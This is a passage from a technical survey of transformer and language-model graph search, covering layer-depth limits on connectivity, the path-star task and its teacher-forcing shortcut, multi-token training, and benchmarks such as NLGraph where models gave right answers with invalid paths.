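With L layers, such a transformer can provably solve connectivity on every graph of diameter up to 3^L. Suppose each node's token lists all the nodes within r hops. Two of these lists overlap if their nodes are at most 2r hops apart. Attention can detect the overlap and copy the other node's list, which extends the reach to 3r. The input already covers one hop, so one layer reaches 3 hops, two reach 9 and three reach 27. Let A be the graph's adjacency matrix, with each node also linked to itself. An entry of A^k is positive exactly when a path of at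 most k hops joins the two nodes, and each layer turns A^m into A^(3m).

They also prove that the limit is exact if the weights are nonnegative and the graphs have at least (7/3)·3^L + 2 nodes. Every such network gets some graph of diameter 3^L + 1 wrong. The proof splits into two cases:

- The network sometimes links two unconnected nodes by mistake. One can then keep the few edges responsible for the mistake and lay a path of 3^L + 1 hops through the unused nodes. The result has the required diameter, and the network still gets it wrong.
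- The network never makes such a mistake. Information can then spread no faster than threefold per layer, so the network misses a pair of nodes 3^L + 1 hops apart.

Trained networks were reliable up to roughly these limits. Two-layer networks were about 99% accurate or better on pairs up to 9 hops apart, and three-layer networks on pairs up to 27 hops apart, but neither was reliable at longer distances. Standard two-layer transformers were also reliable only up to 9 hops.

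A chain of ten nodes is nine hops long, so the two-layer models that failed on two chains had enough layers. Ye and colleagues trace the failure to a shortcut. If a network treats all node labels alike, its weights divide into two parts. The algorithmic channel passes information only along the graph and computes the powers of A. The heuristic channel sums over the whole graph and ignores its structure. It effectively computes each node's degree, or number of neighbors, and predicts a path between two nodes if both have high degree.

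This is a good guess on the training graphs, where a node has about 1.5 neighbors on average (19 × 0.08) and nodes with several neighbors tend to belong to the same large component. It is useless on two cliques because every node has nine neighbors.

The algorithmic channel and the shortcut both grow early in training, and their balance then depends on the training data. Unconnected pairs weaken the shortcut because it wrongly links them. Connected pairs that are too far apart for the algorithmic channel to get right strengthen the shortcut, which often classifies them correctly. If the training data contain enough of these distant pairs, the shortcut persists.

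The remedy is to leave out training graphs whose diameter exceeds 3^L. Standard two-layer transformers trained this way generalized to graphs made of two chains or two cliques. Including a small share of graphs above this limit did no harm. However, the training set also needs graphs at the limit. One-layer networks, whose limit is 3, did best when trained on diameters up to 3. They failed on longer chains when trained only on diameters up to 2, and struggled to learn the algorithm when trained on diameters up to 4.

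The need for training graphs at the limit probably explains why extra layers did not help. A three-layer model can handle diameters up to 27, but a 20-node graph has a diameter of at most 19, so none of its training graphs came near the limit. The success of the balanced distribution fits the same explanation. Six layers of path-merging can in theory cover 64 hops, so lookaheads of up to 20 gave the model many deep problems, all within its theoretical reach.

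The proofs about training also assume that the weights are nonnegative and already have the two-channel form, that the loss function is a specially chosen one, and that the penalty for linking unconnected pairs outweighs the reward for linking connected ones. The experiments did not enforce nonnegative weights or the two-channel form, but the networks still behaved as predicted. A bigger concern is how much these networks differ from language models. Each token here starts with the complete list of one node's neighbors and stores at least as many numbers as the graph has nodes. A language model has to collect that list from edges scattered through a prompt, and the selection-inference results suggest that this is a hard part of the task.

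### Grids and separate chains

A model can also learn a graph during training instead of receiving it in the prompt. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, train each four-layer model on a single directed graph. The model takes two node names as input and learns to predict whether the first node can reach the second. They train it on most of the pairs, then test it on unseen ones.

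Accuracy depended on the shape of the graph. On a two-dimensional grid of 100 nodes, with edges running one way along each dimension, the models were almost perfect, and larger models did better. On ten separate chains of ten nodes, accuracy was about 80%, and larger models did no better. Always answering "no" would already score at least 67%, because by the paper's description of the test set, at most a third of the pairs are connected.

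Roy and Saparov use geometry to explain the difference between grids and separate chains. In a grid, one node can reach another exactly when none of its coordinates is larger than the other's, so a model that learns the coordinates can answer by comparing them. They argue that separate chains have no equally simple layout.

This cannot be the full explanation, because two coordinates are enough to represent any number of chains. Suppose the node at position t of chain c is placed at the point (cM + t, −cM + t), where M is larger than the length of a chain. Both coordinates rise along a chain. For two nodes on different chains, one coordinate is higher and the other lower, so neither node can reach the other. A set of separate chains is therefore a two-dimensional grid graph under the paper's definition.

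The graphs also differ in how many connected pairs they contain, which can be counted directly.

| Graph | Connected pairs | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 chains of 5 nodes | 100 | About 60% |
| 10 chains of 10 nodes | 450 | About 80% |
| 5 chains of 20 nodes | 950 | Close to 100% |
| 10 chains of 20 nodes | 1,900 | Close to 100% |
| Two-dimensional grid of 100 nodes | 2,925 | Close to 100% |

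Accuracy rises with the number of connected pairs, but not in every case. For the shortest chains, a test set with 40 connected pairs removes two-fifths of the evidence the model could have learned from. The models did clearly worse on a five-dimensional grid of 100 nodes than on five chains of 20 nodes, even though the grid has more connected pairs (1,418).

For high-dimensional grids and for large numbers of chains, enlarging the graph helped more than enlarging the model. By contrast, extra nodes made learning harder when the graph was given in the prompt. Extra nodes provide more labeled pairs when a model learns one fixed graph, but in a prompt they mostly add edges to search.

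### Does scale fail in general?

Saparov and colleagues conclude that future transformers will not solve the search task with standard training, although they allow that *much* larger models might. An earlier study led by Sanford had more encouraging results. According to Google Research's summary, trained transformers solved connectivity with few parameters and beat graph neural networks, which pass messages along a graph's edges, on tasks with long-range dependencies. But Ye and colleagues' models were also almost perfect on familiar graphs and then failed on two cliques. A high connectivity score is therefore weak evidence that a model follows paths, unless the test includes graphs of other shapes.

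The pessimistic conclusion goes further than its evidence. The successful 41-node model trained on 883 million examples in batches of 1,024. The scaling experiments used batches of 256, and the comparison of graph sizes stopped at 236 million examples. That is a similar number of weight updates, roughly 900,000, but each update drew on a quarter as many examples. The models also sat on a plateau before they solved the task. When learning goes this way, a model that needs twice the budget looks the same at the cutoff as one that will never succeed. (Theorists have proposed a general reason for such plateaus, the globality barrier, which arises when no small part of the input gives a clue to the answer.)

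*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) supports the suspicion about budgets. It studies looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, and reports that training with more loops raises the number of hops a model can learn, without adding parameters, though not in every case. The models took a long time to learn problems with few hops and then progressed quickly to much longer ones. One model that had reached 20 hops needed as few as 50 more training steps to pass 90% accuracy at 21. If training had stopped during the slow early phase, the same models would have looked incapable of long chains.

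A direct follow-up to the 3^L result comes from Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*. They train a single attention layer with K loops on undirected connectivity and then change the number of loops at test time. After t loops, the network's state is

H_t = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) · (P^(3^t) − E).

Here P is a rescaled table of the graph's edges that spreads information one hop at a time, E is a table with the same value for every pair of nodes, and γ is a number that depends on the trained weights. Each loop triples the number of spreading steps. If γ were exactly 1, extra loops would only help. Training settles on a value slightly below 1 because the spreading is still unfinished after K loops, and moving the output toward E reduces the remaining error. Each loop beyond K then moves the output closer to E, until separate components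 look connected.

A model trained with three loops on four-node paths solved 16-node paths perfectly when run for six loops. It missed connections when run for too few loops and reported false ones when run for too many. Three loops can carry information 27 hops, but a 15-hop path needs more loops because the signal must also be strong enough, and it spreads slowly along a path. The paper's formula puts the minimum at about 2.5 loops for a four-node path and 5.5 for a 16-node path.

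Yang and colleagues also trained models with different numbers of loops at equal compute. Models with up to four loops converged, while those with six or eight stayed near their initial error. In a related test on harder graphs, models with six loops solved every test graph when given ten times the compute, but models with eight did not. Models with eight loops succeeded even on the smaller budget when their starting weights put γ closer to 1, although such weights already do fairly well before any training. This network has no softmax or feedforward part and is much simpler than the ones that read edge lists, so its thresholds do not carry over to them.

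The finding that scale does not help is therefore well supported only for small models that are made larger without changing the training method. Saparov and colleagues suggest trying looped transformers and curricula that move from easy problems to hard ones. The 2026 experiments had some success with both, but none repeated the test on which models did poorly, in which a model reads a long, shuffled list of edges and has to find the right one.

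## The path-star task and the limits of next-token training

Developers usually train language models by next-token prediction, in which the model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) that this training can keep a model from learning to search, even when its architecture is capable of it. They designed the path-star task to demonstrate the problem. The graph is a star with several arms of equal length. The prompt lists the edges in random order, then names the center and the node at the end of one arm. The model has to write out that arm from the center to the target.

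*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) gives a small example with three arms of three hops each. A prompt might list its edges as (5,10), (4,9), (2,7), (10,6), (4,8), (1,3), (8,2), (9,1) and (4,5). The start is node 4 and the target is node 7, so the answer is 4, 8, 2, 7.

| Nodes written so far | Edges leaving the last node | Correct next node |
|---|---|---|
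| 4 | (4,8), (4,5), (4,9) | 8 |
| 4, 8 | (8,2) | 2 |
| 4, 8, 2 | (2,7) | 7 |

Only the first step involves a choice, and a guess there is right one time in three. The lookahead is 3, because every wrong arm is as long as the right one. Working backward is much easier, because the only edge into node 7 comes from node 2, and the only edge into node 2 comes from node 8, which is next to the center.

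### The Clever Hans shortcut

In ordinary training, the model predicts each token of the answer with the correct earlier tokens in its input, whatever it would have written itself. This is called teacher forcing. For a prompt p and a correct answer r_1, r_2, and so on, training maximizes

Σ_i log P(r_i | p, r_1, …, r_(i−1)).

When the model has to predict node 2 in the example, its input already contains node 8. It can find the one edge that starts with 8 and copy the node at the other end without using the target. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. Copying along one edge is easy for a transformer, so the model soon predicts every node after the first correctly.

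Once the model can predict those nodes by copying, their error is close to zero and they hardly change the weights any more. The model could otherwise have learned the backward search from them one step at a time, because the answer records that search when read from right to left: 2 comes before 7, and 8 comes before 2.

The model must then learn to predict the first node from the training signal on that node alone. Finding the node requires a chain of backward steps, and one wrong step usually makes the final result wrong, so training doesn't reward a partly correct chain. If there are C possible operations at each of l steps, training may have to search through C^l combinations. With ten operations and four steps, that is 10,000. Bachmann and Nagarajan concede that this estimate can fail. A model that tends to repeat the same operation at every step has only about C possibilities to try,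 and a parallel method such as pointer doubling may avoid the problem altogether.

The model is predicted to pick an arm at random and then follow it without mistakes, usually to the wrong end. It would fail because of that first choice, rather than because small errors add up over a long path. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct first node, a small transformer completed arms of up to 40 nodes almost without error.

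### Results at chance level

They tested a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained 36-layer GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent model that does not use attention. Each model trained on 200,000 graphs of one shape, with node names drawn from 100 numbers, and then faced new graphs of the same shape. The results for GPT-2 Large, in percent, were as follows. (Studies of this task usually count an arm's length in nodes, including the center. The table gives hops.)

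| Arms | Hops per arm | Chance | Ordinary training | First node only | Teacherless | Reversed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 50 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 19 | 50 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With ordinary training, the other two models also scored no better than chance. To check for the shortcut, the researchers put a randomly chosen neighbor of the center into the answer and let the model continue. On graphs with up to ten arms, all three models followed that neighbor's arm to its end at least 95% of the time.

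In the "first node only" experiment, training left out the rest of the answer, so the model had nothing to copy, yet accuracy stayed at chance. The first node is therefore hard to learn even when the shortcut is unavailable. The shortcut removes the help that the later nodes could have given, but it doesn't explain why the first node is so hard without that help.

Teacherless training replaces the answer nodes in the input with a dummy token, so the model has to predict the whole arm from the prompt. GPT-2 Large solved four of the six shapes tested, including one with two arms of nine hops. The smaller transformer solved only the easiest shape, and Mamba solved none. The failed runs scored zero because the models could not fit even the training graphs. In a successful run on five arms, the model learned the nodes nearest the target first, which is the order expected from a backward search.

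In the reversed task, the model writes the arm from the target to the center. Every step is then a simple copy, and only the two models trained from scratch on 20 arms failed. But reversal removes the search, since each backward step gets its own forward pass. The teacherless results are better evidence that a single forward pass can do the whole search.

### Small changes that make the task learnable

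Frydenlund reproduced the failure with a six-layer transformer and two million training graphs, then looked for other causes. One is the order of the edges. When the prompt kept each arm's edges together and put the question before the graph, every run with two to five arms succeeded. This is weak evidence that the model searches the graph, because it can find the first node by looking back a fixed number of positions from the target.

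When the edges were shuffled, standard language models, in which each token can use information only from earlier tokens, never learned the task. A model that reads in both directions and learns by filling in masked nodes did much better. With extra layers and training examples that paired the same graph with different targets, it succeeded in at least 91% of runs for each number of arms. Frydenlund also proved that weights exist that let standard models solve the task, but the proof doesn't show whether training can find them.

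It can, as Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed with eight-layer models of the standard kind. Ordinary training still failed on nine-node graphs, even with 100 million freshly generated examples. Each of these changes made the task learnable, at least on small graphs:

- hiding or replacing some of the earlier answer nodes in the training input;
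- naming a random node on the arm in the question, instead of always the last one;
- mixing arms of different lengths;
- training on trees whose path to the target has extra side branches, then testing on stars.

Changing the node named in the question or varying the arm length gives the model easier versions of the hard step, although the Clever Hans shortcut remains fully available. In the worked example, a question that names node 8 reveals the first node, one that names node 2 requires one backward step, and one that names node 7 requires two. The model can learn these steps one after another, whereas the original task always requires the full chain. Frydenlund gives a similar explanation for the success of Saparov and colleagues, whose training graphs varied in shape and length.

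A change in the data is enough to avoid the failure, which is a strong objection to blaming next-token prediction itself. But the change does not make the task easy. Frydenlund tested at most five arms of 14 hops, and none of the methods kept working as the arms grew longer or more numerous. Under the original conditions, with a fixed training set and the question after the graph, naming a random node worked in only three of 20 runs.

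In another experiment, the models had to list the first node of each arm paired with its last before answering. This requires following each arm but no planning. The models learned to identify both groups of nodes and to put one group in order, but they could not tell which first node belonged with which last node. Only four of 80 runs solved the task. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing the arms from shuffled edges, and the result suggests that choosing an arm is not the main difficulty. Saparov and colleagues' models had similar trouble naming an unvisited child of a given node.

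Part of this trouble arises because the model reads in one direction. It processes each token using only the edges listed before it, so it needs different rules for joining two edges depending on which comes first. When Frydenlund kept each arm's edges in order but interleaved them with those of other arms, ordinary training succeeded.

### Training on more than the next token

In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) changed the training objective. They hid a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and trained the model to predict them from the rest. The model sometimes had to recover a node with its neighbors visible and sometimes with the whole arm hidden. On stars with two arms, this method reached 100% accuracy, against 50% for next-token prediction.

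Adding a reversed copy of each training sequence gave only 49%. This is consistent with Bachmann and Nagarajan's success with reversed paths, because they reversed only the answer. A fully reversed sequence puts the answer before the graph, so the model cannot use the edges to work it out.

In multi-token prediction, a model learns to predict several upcoming tokens at once. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on stars with two arms of four hops. Models trained on next-token prediction stayed at 50% accuracy no matter how much the researchers enlarged the training set or the model. With one extra token to predict during training, models reached 100% with 500,000 examples, although they still wrote one token at a time when tested.

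A proof for a simplified two-layer transformer, on graphs with two arms of two hops, shows how this happens. Predicting the token after next teaches the first layer to attend to the target, because that token is the target itself, which the prompt contains. The second layer can then find the edge that enters the target and copy the node at its other end. With next-token training, both layers have to learn their parts from the same error signal.

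They also tested binary trees, where every node on the path has two children and copying the next edge no longer works as a shortcut. On these trees, next-token training did improve with more data and larger models. Multi-token prediction was still better in most settings, so it does more than block the shortcut.

The evidence on larger stars is mixed. Huang and colleagues found the same backward attention pattern in an eight-layer model on stars with five arms. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) also tested eight-layer models on five-arm stars, but multi-token prediction failed even when the model predicted four tokens at once. Only training the model on the order in which upcoming tokens appear produced a perfect score. Frydenlund also had more success ranking the upcoming nodes by order than predicting them as an unordered set.

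Multi-token prediction has other limits. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025), one-layer models trained this way did better on the harder test paths than models trained on next-token prediction, but the accuracy of two-token prediction fell as the graphs grew. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that training on several future tokens made models clearly worse at predicting the next token in story text.

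### When the weights hold the graph

In the path-star experiments described so far, the model reads the graph in its prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) instead had the model memorize a single large star. Some training examples have a node as the input and one of its neighbors as the target, and together they cover every edge. Others have the last node of an arm as the input and the whole path from the center as the target. The model is tested on arms whose full paths never appeared in training.

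This time, next-token training succeeded, with arms of six to ten hops and graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. It worked even when the researchers trained only on the first node of each path. In some settings, accuracy on unseen arms reached 100%. A star of 50,000 nodes with ten-hop arms has about 5,000 arms, so guessing would almost never work.

The explanation is how the model stores the edges. Let Φ(u) be the transformer's list of numbers for the node name u. One way to memorize a graph is to give the nodes unrelated lists and keep the edges in a separate table W, so that the score for a step from u to v is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v). Getting from the end of an arm to its first node then takes a chain of lookups, which should be as hard to learn as in the original task. The alternative, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues call geometric memory, is to arrange the lists so that the dot product Φ(u)·Φ(v) is large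 for nodes that are close together in the graph, which gives all the nodes on an arm similar lists. In the small example, the model would only need to compare nodes 5, 8 and 9 with node 7 and pick the most similar.

Their measurements support this account. The first and last nodes of an arm were more similar to each other than to those of other arms, even in models trained only on single edges. After further training on first nodes alone, these models also did well on unseen arms. When the researchers froze the nodes' lists at their starting values, the models failed.

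It is less clear why training produces this arrangement. On a tiny star, a lookup table could fit the edges after two training steps, while the geometry took about 100. The researchers trace the effect to a known tendency of a much simpler network but leave the question open for deep models.

The result does not carry over to graphs in a prompt. The node names change places in each example, so no fixed arrangement can put 7 near 8, and the model would have to work out a new arrangement within each forward pass. Storing a large star in the weights also required training examples that included every edge in both directions.

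### What this means for large pretrained models

The path-star results show that a model can fit its training examples perfectly and still do no search, even when the test graphs are of the same kind. Low training error on texts that contain correct paths is therefore not evidence that a model can find such paths.

These results do not show that next-token training prevents large models from learning to search. The largest model Bachmann and Nagarajan tested was GPT-2 Large, and they note that a model that had seen step-by-step path-finding in pretraining might solve the task. Ordinary text probably contains chains of many lengths and questions about their intermediate steps, and this kind of variety helped in Frydenlund's experiments. But Frydenlund trained only tiny models from scratch, so neither side has tested its explanation on a large model. Some large models also no longer train on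 the next token alone. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses a form of multi-token prediction.

It is also unclear how far the problem extends beyond graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that it affects story writing, where an author may have to plan the ending before the beginning, but they did not test this. Frydenlund expects it mainly where a model has to rebuild a graph from shuffled edges. Huang and colleagues compared training methods on two other planning tasks. Predicting seven tokens at once raised accuracy from 10% to 87% on a logic task, in which the model must find true/false values that satisfy a formula, but only from 60% to 65% on an arithmetic puzzle.

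The failure also depends on having to name the first node immediately. A model that first writes the arm backward from the target only has to look up one edge at a time, and in the reversed-path experiments, even small models learned this easily when the training data demonstrated it. Without such examples, models may not discover the backward order. When Frydenlund let models list the arm's nodes in any order before answering, they did not adopt it.

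## Small-graph benchmarks and the shortcuts they exposed

Large pretrained models are trained on far more text than small single-task transformers, and may have learned a search method from it. The first benchmarks to test this used graphs of 5 to 35 nodes and relied heavily on yes/no questions. Models scored above chance, but later checks showed that when they correctly answered "yes", they often gave a path that did not exist.

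### Writing a graph as text

One sample problem from Wang and colleagues has seven nodes and eight undirected edges. A prompt can present this graph in several ways.

| Format | The sample graph |
|---|---|
| Edge list | (0,4) (1,2) (1,3) (1,6) (2,5) (2,6) (3,5) (5,6) |
| Adjacency list | 0: 4; 1: 2, 3, 6; 2: 1, 5, 6; 3: 1, 5; 4: 0; 5: 2, 3, 6; 6: 1, 2, 5 |
| Adjacency matrix | Seven rows of seven digits; the row for node 1 is 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 |
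| Sentences | "Node 0 is connected to node 4", and so on |

These formats contain the same information, but finding a node's neighbors takes more work in some than in others. To find the neighbors of node 5, a model has to check all eight pairs in the edge list, while the adjacency list puts those neighbors side by side. In *Revisiting the Graph Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models*, Dai, Wen and colleagues (2024) estimate that searching a graph with N nodes and E edges takes on the order of N·E steps with an edge list and N² with an adjacency list. A matrix takes N² digits even if the graph has very few edges.

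Wang and colleagues used the edge list and asked whether a path connects nodes 4 and 5. None does, because the only edge at node 4 leads to node 0, which has no other neighbor. GPT-4 got this right. GPT-3.5 answered yes and gave the path 4→0→6→2→5, although no edge runs between 0 and 6.

### NLGraph and its two special sets

The problem comes from NLGraph, a 2023 benchmark of eight tasks that range from connectivity to maximum flow. Its standard version has 5,902 problems, 2,232 of them about connectivity. The main model tested was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, from 2022. Its accuracy on connectivity depended on the size of the graph and on the prompt.

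| Prompt | 5–10 nodes | 11–25 nodes | 26–35 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83.8 | 72.8 | 63.4 |
| Four solved examples | 93.8 | 83.8 | 76.6 |
| Four examples with written reasoning | 94.3 | 82.2 | 77.2 |
| Instruction to reason, no examples | 79.6 | 65.8 | 68.5 |
| Majority vote over five reasoned answers | 93.2 | 84.5 | 82.8 |

The model scored above the 50% expected by chance even on the largest graphs. It did much worse when it had to name a path. On shortest-path problems with weighted edges and only 11 to 20 nodes, it found the shortest path 29.5% of the time when given examples with written reasoning.

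Wang and colleagues suspected that the model was judging whether nodes were connected by how often the prompt mentioned them. A node with many edges appears often in an edge list and is also more likely to be connected to any other node. They built two sets of 120 problems on which this shortcut fails. In the chain set, each graph is made of separate chains, and the question is about the two ends of one chain, which are connected even though each appears only once in the list. In the clique set, each graph is made of separate, densely linked groups, and the question is about two nodes from different groups, which appear often but are not connected.

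| Prompt | Ordinary problems | Chains (answer always yes) | Cliques (answer always no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 74.7 | 51.7 | 60.8 |
| Solved examples | 83.3 | 45.0 | 73.3 |
| Examples with written reasoning | 85.3 | 40.8 | 85.0 |
| Instruction to reason, no examples | 66.0 | 92.5 | 52.5 |
| Majority vote | 82.7 | 44.2 | 83.3 |

If the model counted node mentions, it should do worse on both sets. The first two rows fit that pattern. The third doesn't, because accuracy halved on chains but hardly changed on cliques. Path length may explain that row better, since the two ends of a chain are as far apart as possible. A model that misses long paths will answer no, which is wrong for every chain and right for every clique. With only an instruction to reason, the model may have leaned toward yes. The two sets show that scores on random graphs don't carry over to other shapes, but counting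 mentions is only one possible reason. The evidence for a degree shortcut is stronger in small trained transformers, where researchers could analyze the computation directly.

### Why the hard set became too easy

In 2025, Rameshkumar and colleagues tested newer models on the NLGraph problems with 26 to 35 nodes. Scored on full paths, GPT-4o reached 75% and DeepSeek-V3 79%, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini reached 96% and 99%. These figures are not strictly comparable with the 63–83% for text-davinci-003, because that model had to handle unconnected pairs but did not have to give a path.

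A near-perfect score on this set is weak evidence of search ability, because the graphs are dense. By the formula for random graphs, even the sparsest have an average path of only about 1.8 hops, and lookahead can't exceed path length. In a random graph with 26 nodes and an edge probability of 0.3, about 93% of pairs either share an edge or have a neighbor in common. At a probability of 0.7, practically all of them do. A model can therefore solve nearly every problem by looking for a node adjacent to both the start and the target.

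Another sample problem shows how forgiving such graphs are. It has 14 nodes and 46 edges, and asks for a path between nodes 6 and 3. GPT-3.5 went through node 0 and GPT-4 through node 2. Both paths are valid, and both models overlooked the edge that joins 6 and 3 directly. (In this graph, 12 nodes form a dense group and the other two have an edge only to each other, so the generator apparently splits some graphs into groups. The estimate of 1.8 hops assumes a single random graph. For a group of 13 nodes with an edge probability of 0.3, the same formula gives about 2.)

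### Right answers with invalid paths

Dai and colleagues found that earlier benchmarks contained mostly node pairs one or two hops apart, so they built a more balanced set. For each graph size, it has 50 connected pairs at each distance from one to five hops. The undirected version adds 200 pairs in separate components and 50 pairs in which one node has no edges. The prompt asks the model to write a path if there is one, and a program checks whether every edge in it exists. For the largest graphs, written as edge lists, the results in percent were as follows.

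| Pair | GPT-4: right answer | GPT-4: right answer and valid path | Llama 3 70B: right answer | Llama 3 70B: right answer and valid path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 hops apart | 100 | 86 | 100 | 92 |
| 3–4 hops apart | 93 | 69 | 92 | 59 |
| 5 hops apart | 90 | 58 | 94 | 42 |
| In separate components | 34 | – | 20 | – |
| One node without edges | 92 | – | 84 | – |

Llama 3's yes/no accuracy on connected pairs hardly fell as the distance grew, but at five hops, more than half of its correct answers came with an invalid path. It also answered yes for 80% of the pairs in separate components (fourth row). A model that answers yes this often will do well on connected pairs at any distance, which explains the high accuracy.

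Pairs in which one node has no edges were easy because such a node does not appear among the edges in either an edge list or an adjacency list. A model can validly infer from this absence that the node is isolated, without searching the graph.

The format also affected which errors the models made. With an adjacency list, GPT-4 gave valid paths for 76% of the five-hop pairs, compared with 58% for the edge list. On the smallest graphs, however, it correctly rejected only 53% of the pairs in separate components, compared with 69% for the edge list. In directed graphs, GPT-4's accuracy on pairs with a path only in the opposite direction fell from about 85% on the smallest graphs to between 53% and 59% on the largest.

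Another test used WN18RR, a knowledge graph of English words and the relations between them. Given an edge list with the real entity names, GPT-4 correctly answered that a path existed for 92% of the pairs more than five hops apart, but gave a valid path for only 5%. It also answered that a path existed for 92% of the pairs whose only path ran the wrong way, so its correct answers for distant pairs were not evidence that it had found a path. When codes replaced the names, the share of one-hop pairs with a valid path fell from 97% to 64%, so meaningful names helped with short paths. Giving the model an adjacency list and telling it to use BFS raised its accuracy at rejecting paths in the wrong direction from 24% to 43%, but the share of the most distant pairs with a valid path stayed at 3%.

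Copying errors alone are unlikely to explain models' invalid paths, which could come from misreading the graph or from searching it badly. Dai and colleagues tested how well models read graphs by having them convert graphs from one format to another. On graphs of 16 to 25 nodes, GPT-4 copied every adjacency list correctly, but it converted only 66% of them into correct edge lists and only 50% of edge lists into correct adjacency lists. These graphs have about 110 edges on average, and a single error makes the whole answer wrong, so a model that handled each edge correctly 99.4% of the time would also score about 50%. At that rate, it would still get all five edges of a five-hop path right 97% of the time.

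In *GRAIN*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) more directly separate reading a graph from searching it. They trained the same four-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways on graph problems hidden in ordinary prose. One version learned to solve the problems in text and found 22% of the shortest paths. The other learned to write the graph down in a fixed format and pass it to a program, and got 99.6% right. The second version could hardly have done so without reading the graphs almost perfectly, but the program did the searching and the arithmetic on edge weights.

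### How far format and names matter

*Talk Like a Graph* (Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi, 2024), an early study of wording, compared nine ways of writing the same graphs for Google's PaLM 62B. Some used numbered nodes, while others described friendships between James, Robert and Linda, or between characters from *Game of Thrones*. When asked to list a node's neighbors, the model was right 53.8% of the time with an adjacency list, 19.8% with an edge list and 4.0% with the friendship sentences. This task covers a single hop, so a model that fails at it is unlikely to follow a path correctly. The friendship sentences gave the highest accuracy, 82.0%, on whether a graph contains a cycle, but always answering yes would have done equally well because 82% of the graphs contained one.

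*GraphOmni* (Xu, Jian and colleagues, 2025) combined seven formats with nine prompt styles and seven kinds of random graph. No combination was best throughout. For GPT-4o, changing the format and prompt could change accuracy on the same task by up to 40 points. The scores below, in percent, are averages over all the combinations for graphs of 20 to 30 nodes, and they also show how much the form of the question matters.

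| Model | Connectivity (yes/no) | Shortest path | BFS order |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 92.0 | 88.6 | 32.5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 97.0 | 87.9 | 26.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.6 | 75.0 | 21.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 84.1 | 72.5 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.6 | 23.0 | 0.6 |

The last column is for listing the nodes in the order BFS visits them. One misplaced node makes the whole answer wrong, which accounts for part of the gap. Random answers score 66% on connectivity in this set, so Llama 3.1's 74.6% is only 8.6 points better than chance. When Xu and colleagues tried real social and molecular graphs, strong models came close to 100% on connectivity. Many of these graphs are a single component, so the answer for them is always yes.

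Newer models are still sensitive to how a graph is presented. *GTA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on four graph formats. On connectivity in sparse graphs, accuracy ranged from 60.5% in the worst format to 89.1% in the best. Matrices worked best for dense graphs and ordinary sentences for sparse ones. The strongest reasoning models were less sensitive to the format but still affected by it.

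Extra training on graph problems does not reliably remove it either. In *Lost in Serialization*, Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2026) separately changed the node numbers, the arrangement of the edges and the surface format. They compared small Qwen models with G1, the same models after further training on graph problems, first on worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning. When the nodes were randomly renumbered, G1's numerical answers varied less than Qwen's, mostly because more of them were correct. But G1 had also learned some incidental patterns in the numbering. In one task, which involves pairing nodes from two groups, the original problems always gave the lower numbers to one group. Renumbering removed that pattern, and accuracy dropped.

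G1 was more sensitive than Qwen to changes in arrangement and format. Counting the components of a graph is the task closest to connectivity, and the 7-billion-parameter models got these percentages right:

| Model | Original edge list | Shuffled edge list | Adjacency list | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 42 | 32 | 42 | 22 |
| G1 | 92 | 61 | 84 | 43 |

The original list gives edges in breadth-first order, which tends to keep nearby edges together. Shuffling removes that order. (Edge order also affects accuracy on long chains.) G1 lost 31 points and Qwen only 10, but G1 remained far ahead in every format. G1's extra training taught it something general about components, but also something that works only with the familiar layout. Larger models without this training varied less across formats. The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss averaged 88% in three of the four surface formats tested.

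Node names can also affect accuracy. Yuan and colleagues described each graph using four kinds of node name and two wordings, one standard and one set in a realistic situation such as delivery planning. Open models lost a lot of accuracy when the names were random codes. Closed models were generally more robust, but their scores varied unpredictably with the kind of name.

### What a yes/no score can show

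A score near 100% on a balanced set rules out guessing and constant answers, but on dense graphs a model could still reach it by searching for a single shared neighbor. Scores in the middle of the range are harder to interpret. On the undirected set of Dai and colleagues, a model that answers yes unless a node is missing from the list would get 60% right. GPT-3.5 scored 58% to 59% on the largest graphs.

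A low score is ambiguous too, because the same model may do nearly 30 points better with another format. Testing several formats helps separate failures to read the graph from failures to search it. For connected pairs, a program can check the stated path edge by edge. A "no" answer has no path to check, so the unconnected pairs need to look connected. In the clique set, for example, both nodes have many neighbors, and only a search can show that they belong to different groups.

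## Chains of relations and remembered facts

In most of the tests so far, every edge means the same thing, and the prompt lists all of them. In relational chaining, each link has its own meaning, such as "mother of", and the model has to combine these meanings along the path. In questions about remembered facts, the prompt omits the links, so the model has to retrieve them from its weights. Both kinds of question get harder with every hop, but for different reasons.

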